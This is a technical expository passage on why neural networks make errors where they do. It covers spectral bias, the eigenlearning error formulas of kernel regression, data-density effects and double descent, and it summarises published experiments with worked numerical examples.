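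In the feature-learning regime, the kernel changes during training, so its initial eigenvalues no longer determine how quickly each part of the error shrinks. A pattern with a small initial eigenvalue can become easy to learn once the network develops features that suit it. Predictions based on the initial kernel may therefore include errors that the trained network doesn't make. The lazy picture may still be useful for some current systems. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models (training them further on a narrower task) is close to linear in the parameters.

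### Slow waves before fast ones

In the circle example with evenly spread data, the eigenfunctions are sine waves, and the eigenvalue of a wave with q crests falls roughly as 1/q². A wave with nine crests therefore takes about nine times as long to learn as a wave with three. Spectral bias is the network's tendency to learn the slowly varying parts of a function first.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues demonstrated this bias in finite networks. They trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the waves in order from lowest frequency to highest. The order was the same when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so the network was not just fitting the largest waves first. After training,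 random changes to the parameters also damaged the network's fit to the high-frequency waves more than its fit to the low-frequency ones.

Another experiment used MNIST to test how the bias affects learning from noisy labels. The network learned to separate two classes of digits, with a wave added to the labels as noise. Slowly varying noise raised the error on new digits. With rapidly varying noise, the error first fell almost as low as it would have without noise, then rose later as the network began to fit the noise. Stopping training early can therefore filter out noise that varies faster than the signal.

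*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves a version of this for wide two-layer networks. After T steps, the error in all the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues of at least λ is at most 2(1 − λ)^T times its starting size, plus a small constant. This bound holds for arbitrary labels. The required width depends on λ, so a network too narrow to fit the whole target can still learn its slowly varying parts.

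For data spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere, and their degree corresponds to frequency. Cao and colleagues show that in a high dimension d, the eigenvalue for a small even degree k is at least of order d^(1−k). If that bound is tight, a pattern of degree 4 in 100 dimensions takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as a pattern of degree 2.

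They also trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 points in ten dimensions. The target combined harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4, and the network learned them in that order. The network still learned lower degrees faster in three experiments with unevenly spread data, where spherical harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions.

The target had no harmonic of degree 3 because the eigenvalue for that degree is exactly zero. Units in this network add no constant to their weighted sums, and ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, so f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x whatever the weights are. If the difference between the true answers at x and −x is not linear in x, the network must be wrong at x or −x for some x, however long it trains. This prediction of failure is unusually definite, although it depends on knowing something about the target. Adding constants to the units removes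 the defect.

### Where the errors should be

The results so far concern patterns that extend over the whole input space. To apply to particular inputs, the theory must account for differences in data density. Basri and colleagues did this for inputs on a circle divided into regions of constant density. They proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the time needed to learn a wave of frequency κ everywhere is at most of order κ²/p*, where p* is the lowest density on the circle.

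In experiments with three regions whose data densities were in the ratio 1:2:4, the learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89, so each region's speed was nearly proportional to its own density. The time to learn a wave of frequency κ at an input with local density p is roughly proportional to κ²/p. Doubling the frequency therefore slows learning about as much as removing three quarters of the nearby data.

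The evidence is weaker in higher dimensions. For inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, Basri and colleagues conjecture that learning time grows as κ^d/p, where κ is the target's frequency and p is the data density. On an ordinary sphere, they compared halves whose densities differed by factors of 2, 3 and 4. The network learned the target only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast on the denser half, and they attribute the shortfall to the experiment's sensitivity to sampling. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that low-frequency parts are still learned first when the data are unevenly spread, without assuming regions of constant density.

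Uneven data density also makes early stopping less effective. Suppose the signal varies slowly and the noise varies quickly. By the time the network has learned the signal where data are sparse, it may already have fitted the noise where data are dense, in which case no single stopping time is right for both regions.

More training cannot remove every error in fast-varying regions, because the data may not reveal the fast variation at all. If the twelve thermometers on the ring road are evenly spaced, a temperature wave with eleven crests around the ring gives the same twelve readings as a wave with one crest. Kernel regression with the bell-curve kernel produces almost entirely the slow wave, because it has a much smaller norm. If the true pattern is the fast wave, the fit is correct at every thermometer, but between thermometers it is wrong by up to almost twice the wave's amplitude.

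Both mechanisms lead to the group prediction that errors should concentrate where the target varies quickly relative to the spacing of the data. P(x) depends only on the spacing, so this prediction adds information about how the target varies. It would also explain the errors on the Doppler function, although that network may instead have been too small to represent the fast oscillations.

Using the prediction requires knowing roughly how quickly the target varies near each input. Very different labels on neighbouring training examples suggest rapid variation, but smooth labels do not rule it out, since the twelve readings from the fast wave look perfectly smooth. The missing information has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that temperatures change quickly in mountains. Someone with this knowledge could mark certain regions as risky before seeing any new labels. They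 still could not say which inputs in those regions the network will get wrong, because a fitted curve that misses an oscillation crosses the true curve repeatedly and is correct at every crossing.

### The frequency of a function and the frequency in an image

Spectral bias concerns function frequency, which is how quickly a network's output changes as one whole picture changes into another. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) distinguishes this from image frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next within a picture. Spectral bias therefore does not mean that networks struggle with finely detailed images.

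The stripes in a photograph of a zebra produce high image frequencies. If the correct label for every similar photograph is also "zebra", the target function is constant there and should be easy to learn. Two blurry images may contain only low image frequencies, but if a tiny change in shading changes the correct label, the target function varies rapidly between them.

The two kinds of frequency are related, however. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 most readily learn functions of the low image frequencies that are common in natural images. A likely reason is that natural images differ from one another much more in their broad areas of light and dark than in their fine texture. A function that relies on fine texture must respond strongly to small differences between inputs, which gives it a high function frequency. This relationship depends on the dataset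 and the task, so the amount of detail in a single image does not by itself predict whether a network will misclassify it.

### Activation functions, depth and the shape of the data

Whether a network has spectral bias depends partly on its activation function. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) compares ReLU with a "Hat" activation, which rises from zero to a peak, falls back to zero and stays there. It analyzes a one-layer network in which only the output weights are trained. With n ReLU units, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴, which is about 100 million for 100 units. With suitably scaled Hat units, the ratio stays bounded as n grows.

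A ReLU unit affects the output everywhere on one side of its threshold, so many units must cancel one another precisely to produce a narrow wiggle. Because a Hat unit affects only a short interval, adjusting it leaves the output elsewhere unchanged.

Hong and colleagues predicted from this analysis that Hat networks would show no spectral bias, then tested this on the ten-wave target. The ReLU network's training loss was still about 10⁻³ after 80,000 passes through the data, while the Hat networks reached about 10⁻²² after 800. The runs used different learning rates and starting weights, but the difference is too large to be explained by tuning. Tanh networks showed spectral bias, as ReLU networks did.

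Removing the bias is a disadvantage when the training labels are noisy. In a further test, the error of ReLU networks on clean data depended strongly on the frequency of the label noise, but the error of Hat networks hardly did. Early stopping therefore probably protects Hat networks less against high-frequency noise.

Depth has a milder effect. Basri and colleagues calculated the NTK's eigenvalues for networks of different depths and found that deep networks, unlike shallow ones, should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as frequencies 1 to 5. At high frequencies, learning time grows with frequency at the same rate at every depth.

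The shape of the data matters because learning difficulty depends on how quickly the target varies across the input space, which can be slow even when the target varies quickly along the data. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 points on a closed curve in the plane, with labels given by a sum of waves along the curve. When the curve was a circle, the network learned the high-frequency waves late or not at all. Bending the circle into a flower shape made these waves easier to learn, and adding petals made them easier still. Because the flower curve goes back and forth across the plane, a function that varies slowly over the plane can change rapidly along the curve. Estimating the target's frequency from the order of the data, such as time in a recording, could therefore flag inputs as difficult when they are not.

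In a related experiment, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned to classify points on a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals. Both classified the points on the curve almost perfectly, but they often assigned different classes to the same point away from it. Spectral bias therefore narrows the set of functions that a network might fit to the data, but not to a single function.

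### Changing the kernel on purpose

If small eigenvalues cause networks to learn fast patterns slowly, changing the eigenvalues should change which patterns a network learns. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (2020), using networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. An ordinary ReLU network given this task produces a blurred version of the picture.

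Their remedy is to replace the coordinates v with a list of waves, cos(2πb · v) and sin(2πb · v), for many frequencies b. Because cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β), the inner product of the lists for two pixels v and v′ is Σ cos(2πb · (v − v′)), which depends only on the displacement between them. The NTK is a function of this inner product, so the choice of frequencies controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Higher frequencies make the kernel narrower and raise the eigenvalues of fast patterns.

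In one dimension, Tancik and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 units per layer on 32 points and compared several sets of frequencies. The formula for the output at time t accurately predicted how each set would affect training and test loss. Giving more weight to high frequencies always made the training loss fall faster, but the test loss was lowest at an intermediate setting and rose beyond it, because the networks began to fit spurious oscillations between the training points. The theory therefore predicted the errors from learning too slowly when high frequencies had too little weight and from overfitting when they had too much.

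Tancik and colleagues also found that Fourier features helped networks trained on a quarter of an image's pixels to predict the rest. Average accuracy rose from 19.3 to 25.6 decibels for natural images and from 18.4 to 30.5 for images of text, which means the mean squared error fell by factors of about 4 and 16. The larger gain for text fits the spectral bias explanation, because letters have many sharp edges. The network's input is a position in the image, so sharp edges in the image are high-frequency parts of the function it has to learn.

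The experiments are strong evidence for the mechanism in problems with few input dimensions and dense data, but the quantitative forecast is harder to extend. Tancik and colleagues could use the formula to choose frequencies only for small one-dimensional problems, and even there they needed the true values at validation points. For pictures, they tried different frequency ranges on separate images and kept the best. They also trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, while the formula assumes plain gradient descent. Training the frequencies together with the weights did not help because the frequencies barely changed.

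## Error formulas for very wide networks

If a very wide network trains in the lazy regime and its output starts near zero, it ends training at a kernel regression fit. Its errors depend only on the kernel, the target function and the training examples. Since work by Peter Sollich in 2001, physicists and statisticians have derived formulas for the expected test error, averaged over the choice of training examples. Most of the theorems described earlier give only upper limits on the error. Simon, Dickens and colleagues simplified these formulas in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) and built them around a quantity whose total depends only on the number of examples.

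### A fixed budget of learnability

The target can be written as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, f = Σ vᵢφᵢ, scaled so that each φᵢ² averages 1 over the data distribution. When the target is a single eigenfunction φᵢ, Simon and colleagues define its learnability as the average of φᵢ(x)f̂(x) over all inputs, where f̂ is the fit after training on n examples. Learnability measures how much of φᵢ the fit has recovered. It is 0 with no training examples and never exceeds 1.

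When the fit passes exactly through the data, the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to n for any kernel.

1. The fit depends linearly on the training labels, so f̂ = Tf, where the linear operator T depends on the kernel and the training inputs.
2. If f̂ replaces f as the target, the training labels stay the same, because f̂ passes through the data. The fit is therefore f̂ again, which makes T a projection. Its outputs are combinations of the n functions k(·, x₁), …, k(·, xₙ), so it projects onto a space of n dimensions.
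3. The learnabilities are the diagonal entries of T. Their sum is its trace, and the trace of a projection equals the dimension of the space it projects onto, which is n.

For every training set, a kernel that is better at some patterns must be worse at others by exactly the same total amount. The no-free-lunch theorem is similar, but it averages over all possible targets, most of which nobody would want to learn. The kernel result needs only one complete set of patterns, so it can support definite predictions of failure.

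In the parity task, for example, each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer depends on whether the number of +1s is odd. For any kernel that is unchanged when both inputs are rotated together, such as the NTK of a fully connected network, the parity of any subset of positions is an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue depends only on the subset's size. If d is odd, there are 2^(d−1) subsets of odd size, and the full set has the lowest learnability among them. Learnabilities sum to at most n, the number of training examples, so the full set's learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). The expected error is at least (1 − learnability)², so with d = 21, a network in the lazy regime needs at least 307,000 examples, about 15% of all possible inputs, to halve the error of always answering zero.

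For other targets, the theory needs each learnability separately. Simon and colleagues derive

Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the same for every pattern and takes whatever value makes the learnabilities add up to n. The network mostly learns the patterns whose eigenvalues are far above κ and mostly misses those far below it. More examples lower κ. The expected test error is then

E = n / (n − Σ Lᵢ²) × (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²),

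where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, including the test labels. The factor in front is always greater than 1. It measures how strongly the fit magnifies whatever it cannot learn, and noise has the same effect as a part of the target with learnability zero.

### Twenty examples and fifty patterns

Suppose a kernel has fifty eigenfunctions in three groups, and the network is trained on 20 noise-free examples. With κ = 0.01, the learnabilities add up to 9 + 5 + 6 = 20, the number of examples, as required. Their squares add up to 11.8, so the factor in front is 20/(20 − 11.8), or about 2.44.

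| Patterns in the group | Eigenvalue | Learnability | Expected error if the target is one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.0025 | 0.2 | 1.56 |

On a target from the last group, the network does worse than if it had learned nothing, since always answering zero would give an error of 1. Of the network's error, 0.8² = 0.64 arises because the average fit recovers only a fifth of the pattern, and the other 0.92 comes from variation between training sets. The theory also gives the variance of each fitted coefficient, E × Lᵢ²/n, and by this formula the ten easiest patterns account for about 0.63 of the 0.92. The network is fitting easy patterns to data produced by the hard one, much as the readings from the thermometers on the ring road made a wave with eleven crests look like a wave with one.

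The first few training examples can increase the error on some patterns. Simon and colleagues show that the error on a pattern rises at first if its eigenvalue is below half of Σλᵢ²/Σλᵢ, which is 0.038 here. The middle group meets this condition, and its error rises from 1 to about 1.33 with eight examples, then falls to 0.61 by twenty. On the last group, the network needs about 31 examples before it beats a constant answer of zero.

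Each further example adds exactly one unit of total learnability, which is divided among the patterns in proportion to Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), so patterns with Lᵢ near 1/2 gain the most. A twenty-first example would raise the three learnabilities by about 0.011, 0.030 and 0.020.

The formulas also cover fits with a ridge, a penalty δ on the kernel norm that stops the fit from passing exactly through the data. The learnabilities then add up to n − δ/κ. A ridge has nearly the same effect as stopping training early, with n/δ as the equivalent training time. After short training, κ is close to δ/n, and extra examples hardly reduce the error at a given training time. After long training, κ is close to its value without a ridge, and only extra examples help. Simon and colleagues use this to explain why the test error of ordinary image classifiers barely depends on the size of the training set early in training.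 The distinction could help someone decide whether to address a known weakness in a network by training longer or collecting more data.

### How far to trust the formulas

Unlike the conservation law, the formulas for Lᵢ and E are not theorems, because their derivation treats the eigenfunctions, evaluated at random inputs, as if they were independent Gaussian variables. Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, object that this assumption fails for common kernels. For example, with inputs from a one-dimensional normal distribution and a Gaussian kernel of a certain width, the third and all higher moments of the eigenfunctions grow without limit along the sequence, while Gaussian variables of fixed variance have fixed moments. They argue that such assumptions can make predictions too optimistic, and they prove upper bounds on the average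 error under much weaker conditions. But those bounds hold only up to unspecified constants, so they cannot replace a numerical forecast.

The numerical evidence favours the formulas. Simon and colleagues compared them with kernel regression and with trained networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units. The targets were eigenfunctions on a circle, a hypercube and a sphere, and two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Predicted and measured errors agreed well throughout, and in one problem they still agreed for networks only 20 units wide. The image problems were small, and the researchers left larger tests to others. They also cite work showing that the Gaussian assumption is slightly off for some noisy problems with few input dimensions. So Barzilai and Shamir are right about the assumption, but violating it seems to make predictions of the average error only a little less accurate.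 The evidence gives weaker support to predictions for individual inputs, where a few unusually large eigenfunction values could matter much more.

### From the average to one input

The formula for E gives one number for the whole data distribution. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended it to test inputs from a different distribution. In the notation used here, the fit at an input x, averaged over training sets, is

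Σ Lᵢvᵢφᵢ(x).

Each pattern in the target appears in the fit, shrunk by its learnability. The test distribution enters through an overlap matrix, whose entry Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test inputs. If the test and training distributions are the same, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In general, and leaving out noise in the test labels, the expected squared error is

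Σ Oᵢⱼ (1 − Lᵢ)(1 − Lⱼ) vᵢvⱼ + (E/n) Σ Oᵢᵢ Lᵢ²,

where the first sum runs over all pairs i and j. The entries off the diagonal matter because two badly learned patterns may reinforce each other on the new inputs or cancel out. A change of distribution can therefore lower the error as well as raise it.

A linear target shows both effects. If the training inputs vary in only some of the directions that matter to the target, the fit can't learn the others, and more data from the same source won't remove the error on test inputs that vary in them. Narrow training data can still be the better choice. In one simulation by Canatar and colleagues, the target depended on 60 directions, but 40 of them accounted for about 99.5% of its variance. With fewer than 60 examples, training inputs that varied only in those 40 worked better because the fit had fewer coefficients to learn.

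The test distribution may also consist of a single input x. Then Oᵢⱼ = φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x), and the formula becomes a forecast for that input:

expected squared error at x = (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢφᵢ(x))² + (E/n) Σ Lᵢ²φᵢ(x)².

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the part of the target that the average fit misses at x. The second is the variance of the fit at x across training sets.

For example, suppose the fifty patterns are waves around the ring road, with a sine and a cosine for each number of crests from 1 to 25, and 20 thermometers sit at random points. The easy group contains the waves with 1 to 5 crests, and the middle group contains those with 6 to 10. Suppose also that the true temperature pattern is a single wave with eight crests. The variance term is 0.36 everywhere, because the squares of a sine and a cosine with the same number of crests add up to a constant. The bias term rises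 from 0 where the wave crosses its mean to 0.5 at its crests and troughs, so the expected squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.86.

This is an input-level forecast because it ranks places on the road by expected error before anyone takes a reading. But the ranking comes entirely from the bias term, and computing that term requires knowing where the crests are. If the wave shifts by a quarter of its wavelength, the average error stays at 0.61, but the best and worst places swap.

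### A search for hard images

Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines, labelled −1 and +1. They kept the training distribution uniform over the images and made each image's probability in the test distribution adjustable. Gradient ascent on the predicted error moved probability towards images with large expected errors, and gradient descent moved it towards images with small ones. Images that received high probability in one search tended to receive low probability in the other. The longer either search ran, the more the probability concentrated around one image. This follows from the formula, because the expected error under any test distribution is a weighted average of the expected errors on single images, which is largest when all the weight is on the image with the largest expected error.

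Next, they trained depth-3 networks with 2,000 units in each hidden layer on random samples of the images and measured the error under the uniform, easy and hard test distributions. In all three cases, the measured error followed the predicted curve as the number of training examples grew. The theory therefore identified a set of inputs on which a real, though wide, network did worse than average, and predicted how much worse.

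The result is less useful than it sounds because the coefficients vᵢ depend on the labels of all 1,000 images, including the ones the search picked out. Anyone with those labels could train networks on many random subsets and record the average error on each image, which is what the formula approximates. The formula may save computing time, but it provides no information beyond what the labels already make available. The measured curves also show average errors over weighted sets of images, so they confirm a prediction about groups but do not show how well the theory ranks individual images.

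A supplementary experiment on what the researchers call adversarial attacks has a similar limitation. They added noise to MNIST images, kept those that a kernel method misclassified only after the noise was added, and mixed them with the originals. Gradient ascent gave these altered images considerably more probability than gradient descent did. So the theory predicts larger errors on inputs that had already caused errors, but the experiment did not test whether it could find new failures.

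The eigenlearning formulas also predict the expected squared slope of the fitted function, averaged over inputs. The slope matters because a small change to the input can alter the output a lot only where the function is steep. Simon and colleagues tested the prediction for simple targets on spheres of increasing dimension, and it matched kernel regression well. They did not find that high dimension by itself makes a fit much steeper than its target, which would have explained why image classifiers are so easy to fool. However, the average can be small even if the function is steep near a few inputs, and an attacker could exploit any one of them.

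The same formula can help choose training data when the test distribution is fixed. Canatar and colleagues optimized the training distribution over the eights and nines for a budget of 30 examples. The optimized distribution favoured images close to the centre of their class, with distance measured by the kernel. Training on it reduced the test error, but a distribution optimized for a small budget could do worse than uniform sampling when there were more examples. Here, too, the calculation used the labels of all the images.

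### Forecasts from the covariance of the data

Applying these formulas to images used to require computing the similarity between every pair of images in a large sample and extracting the eigenfunctions numerically. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with a simple approximation that uses only the data's covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of pixels varies together.

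The matrix gives a set of principal directions and the variance γᵢ of the data along each. Let zᵢ be an image's coordinate along direction i, rescaled to have variance 1. The approximate eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials in these coordinates, such as z₁, z₁z₂ and (z₁² − 1)/√2. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is a constant, which depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree, times one factor of γᵢ for each power of zᵢ in the leading term. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, each additional degree multiplies the constant by 1/σ².

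Suppose the two largest variances are 4 and 1, and σ = 4. Relative to the constant pattern, the linear pattern in z₁ has an eigenvalue of 4/16 = 0.25, and the one in z₂ has 1/16 = 0.0625. The quadratic pattern in z₁ has 0.25² = 0.0625, so it is as easy to learn as the linear pattern in z₂. The product z₁z₂ has 0.25 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.016, so it is harder to learn than the other three. Under this approximation, kernel regression will be slow to learn any feature that depends on directions in which the images vary little, or on combinations of many directions.

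Karkada and colleagues proved that the approximation becomes exact for Gaussian data in certain limits, such as when a Gaussian kernel becomes very wide. They then tested it on CIFAR-5m (more than five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and small versions of ImageNet photographs. The tasks included telling vehicles from animals and odd digits from even ones. Combined with the eigenlearning formulas, the approximation predicted how the test error falls as the training set grows. For polynomial targets, it also predicted the actual number of examples kernel regression needs to reach a given error, not only how that number scales.

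They also report where the approximation breaks down:

- **Narrow kernels.** On synthetic data whose largest variance was about 0.8, the approximation failed once the width of a Gaussian kernel fell to about 1 or below.
- **Too few effective dimensions.** For the Laplace kernel and the NTK of ReLU networks, the data must lie close to a sphere, which happens when many directions have comparable variance. The effective dimension, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², should be about 20 or more for the Laplace kernel. For unprocessed CIFAR-5m it is about 9.
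- **Data far from Gaussian.** Agreement was best for CIFAR-10, worse for SVHN, worse again for MNIST, and poor for a table of mushroom characteristics.

Because of the second problem, the researchers rescaled the images for those two kernels, evening out the variances and giving every image the same length. Their learning curves for real labels used Gaussian and Laplace kernels, while those for the NTK used synthetic targets. There is therefore less direct evidence for wide networks on real tasks than the range of datasets suggests. Networks outside the kernel regime did learn the polynomials in the predicted order, which is somewhat encouraging. Their training time grew roughly as 1/√λ instead of 1/λ, so a pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about ten times as long to learn.

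The covariance matrix supplies the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions but not the coefficients vᵢ, so the forecasts need more than the "only raw data statistics" mentioned in the title. For real tasks, Karkada and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 80,000 labelled images. They write that recovering all the coefficients from a sample is exactly as hard as the original learning problem. With 80,000 labels, one can predict the performance of a kernel method trained on fewer examples. This is useful for comparing kernels, since the same coefficients apply to all of them, but someone who has 80,000 labels and wants an accurate classifier will train on all the labels instead.

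### What one has to know about the target

The formula for E is usually called the omniscient risk estimator because it assumes full knowledge of the target. How serious this limitation is depends on the level of prediction.

For the average error, partial knowledge is enough. The formula uses only the squares vᵢ², added up over patterns with the same eigenvalue, so on the ring road it does not matter where the crests are. With a ridge, even this is unnecessary. Simon and colleagues give the relation

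training error = (δ/nκ)² × test error,

in which κ depends on the kernel and the inputs but not on the labels. Suppose we add a ridge of 0.05 to the worked case and raise n to 25, which leaves κ at 0.01. The ratio is then (0.05/0.25)² = 0.04, so the expected test error is 25 times the training error, whatever the target. Two groups, led by Arthur Jacot in 2020 and Alexander Wei in 2022, derived estimators of the average error that need only the training data. Wei's group found excellent agreement for kernel regression on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with empirical NTKs taken from a standard image classifier. Without a ridge, the relation is useless because both the training error and the ratio are zero.

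The requirement is much harder to avoid for a single input. The bias term depends on every coefficient and its sign, which are already enough to compute the right answer, Σ vᵢφᵢ(x). Knowing only some of the coefficients is of limited help, because the training data reveal most about patterns with high learnability, while the bias term multiplies each coefficient by 1 − Lᵢ and so depends mainly on patterns with low learnability.

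Another limitation is that the formulas average error over training sets. In the worked case, 59% of the expected error on the hardest patterns comes from variation between training sets, so two networks trained on different samples can fail in different places. The average is useful for planning before anyone has collected the data. Once a particular training set exists, the kernel regression formula k(x, X)K⁻¹y gives the wide network's actual output at x, so averaging is unnecessary.

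One could replace the unknown coefficients with an assumption about them. Suppose each vᵢ is random, with mean zero and variance λᵢ, so that the target is a typical draw from the Gaussian process with this kernel. Without noise or a ridge, the average of E over such targets is nκ, and the two terms of the forecast at x combine into

expected squared error at x = κ Σ Lᵢφᵢ(x)².

This quantity contains no labels and no coefficients. In the worked case, its average over all inputs is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, while the target's total variance is 1.075. It is also the average of P(x)² over training sets, where P(x) is the standard deviation of the Gaussian process from the section on theorems. So removing the target's coefficients from the error formulas again leaves a measure of how well the training inputs cover x.

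## Double descent and benign overfitting

Very wide networks magnify label noise by a factor of n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²), which can be barely above 1 or enormous, and the added error may be larger at some inputs than at others. Linear regression is simple enough that we can work out when the factor becomes enormous and which inputs are affected most.

### The smallest exact fit

Linear regression predicts x · β, where x is a list of p features and β is a list of p coefficients. Let the n training inputs be the rows of a table X, and let y be the list of their labels. With fewer features than examples, usually no β fits every label, and least squares chooses the β with the smallest total squared error. With more features than examples, infinitely many choices of β usually fit exactly. The minimum-norm solution is the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum:

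β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2), with label 5. The coefficients (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit it exactly. The sum of their squares is 25 for the first pair and 5 for the second. No exact fit has a sum below 5, so the minimum-norm solution is (1, 2).

Gradient descent from β = 0 converges to this minimum-norm solution, even though the loss doesn't include the norm. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to β, so β remains a linear combination of them, and only one exact fit has that form. This solution is the same as kernel regression with the kernel x · x′. If the features are a network's gradients at the start of training, that kernel is the NTK, so the calculations below also apply to very wide networks in the lazy regime.

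### How noise reaches a new input

*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) derives the error of such a fit at a single input. Its model is y = Xβ* + e, where β* is the best possible list of coefficients and e is whatever the best linear rule misses. The entries of e can be random noise or a regular pattern that no linear rule can express.

1. The singular value decomposition splits X into directions. Direction r has a unit vector vᵣ in feature space, a unit vector uᵣ with one entry per training example, and a singular value sᵣ, which measures how much the training inputs vary along vᵣ.
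2. The component of the labels along uᵣ is sᵣ(vᵣ · β*) + uᵣ · e. To recover the coefficient vᵣ · β*, regression divides by sᵣ, and so it divides the noise by sᵣ too.
3. A new input x multiplies each coefficient by its own coordinate x · vᵣ. The noise therefore adds an error at x of

Σᵣ (x · vᵣ)(uᵣ · e) / sᵣ.

For example, two directions might have singular values 2 and 0.1, with a noise component of 0.1 along each. A test input one unit along the first direction would then have an error of 0.1/2 = 0.05, and one unit along the second would have an error of 0.1/0.1 = 1.0. The same noise causes twenty times as much error in the direction where the training inputs hardly vary.

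When p is greater than n, there is a second source of error. Some part of x usually lies outside every direction in which the training inputs vary, and the minimum-norm solution predicts as if that part had no effect. For the kernel x · x′, the length of that part is P(x), the measure of poor coverage from the section on theorems. Training inputs that vary only slightly along a direction can cause a larger error than inputs that don't vary along it at all. If the true coefficient along a direction is 0.3 and the training inputs don't vary along it, a unit step in that direction produces an error of 0.3. If they vary slightly, with s = 0.1, the noise in the example adds an error of 1.0.

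If the noise is independent across examples, with variance σ², the expected squared error it causes at x is σ² Σᵣ (x · vᵣ)²/sᵣ². This expression contains no labels, so we can use it to rank individual inputs by their sensitivity to noise without knowing the answers. However, it gives only the expected size of one kind of error. The actual error depends on e, so the model may still predict well on an input with a high score. The ranking also assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

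### Why the error peaks

Small nonzero singular values are most likely when the number of examples n equals the number of features p. In that case, the smallest singular value is small unless the last example has a large component in the one direction the others leave uncovered, and a random example rarely does. With fewer examples, the uncovered directions have singular values of exactly zero, and the minimum-norm solution has no component in them. With many more examples, the data cover every direction well.

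The formulas from the previous section show how large the effect is. Suppose the features are independent and all have variance 1. If p exceeds n, every learnability is n/p, and noise adds σ²n/(p − n) to the expected squared error, measured against clean answers. If p is below n, every learnability is 1, and noise adds σ²p/(n − p). For 100 training examples this gives:

| Number of features | Error added by noise, as a multiple of σ² |
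|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 110 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

In double descent, test error first falls as a model grows, because a larger model can express more of the target. It then rises towards the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit the data, and falls again beyond it. The second descent doesn't always end lower than the first. With 1,000 equally important features, for example, the minimum-norm fit recovers on average only a tenth of each true coefficient. A larger model does better only if its minimum-norm fit suits the target.

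Schaeffer and colleagues found a sharp peak in the test error of ordinary linear regression on three public datasets, on life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. They then removed the three factors in the error formula one at a time, by discarding small singular values, projecting the test inputs onto the leading directions of the training data, or replacing the labels with ones that a linear rule could fit perfectly. Each change eliminated the peak, so the explanation is very well tested for linear regression.

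### Double descent in trained networks

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced the name "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with random wave features, which amounts to a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. With 10,000 features, the model fitted the training digits but could not classify new ones. As they added more features, the error on new digits fell below the minimum it had reached with fewer than 10,000, and the kernel method with infinitely many features did best. The error followed the same curve in random forests, which average many decision trees. For a fully trained network with one hidden layer and 4,000 training digits, the threshold for fitting the training data was about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of a training example and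 a class, which takes only about 50 hidden units.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the experiments to larger networks. For the image tasks, they used ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and a simpler five-layer convolutional network, varying the width of the layers. For translation, they used transformers, the architecture behind current language models. To add label noise, they replaced a given share of the training labels with random wrong ones.

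| Network | Task | Added label noise | Test error as the network grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | None | Plateau near the threshold |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 15% | Peak |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | None | Peak |
| Five-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-100 | None | Peak |
| Transformer | German–English translation | None | Peak |

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine where these peaks occur, because longer training or a different optimizer moves them. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. They hypothesize that increasing this complexity reduces test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, n, but may increase test error when the two are close.

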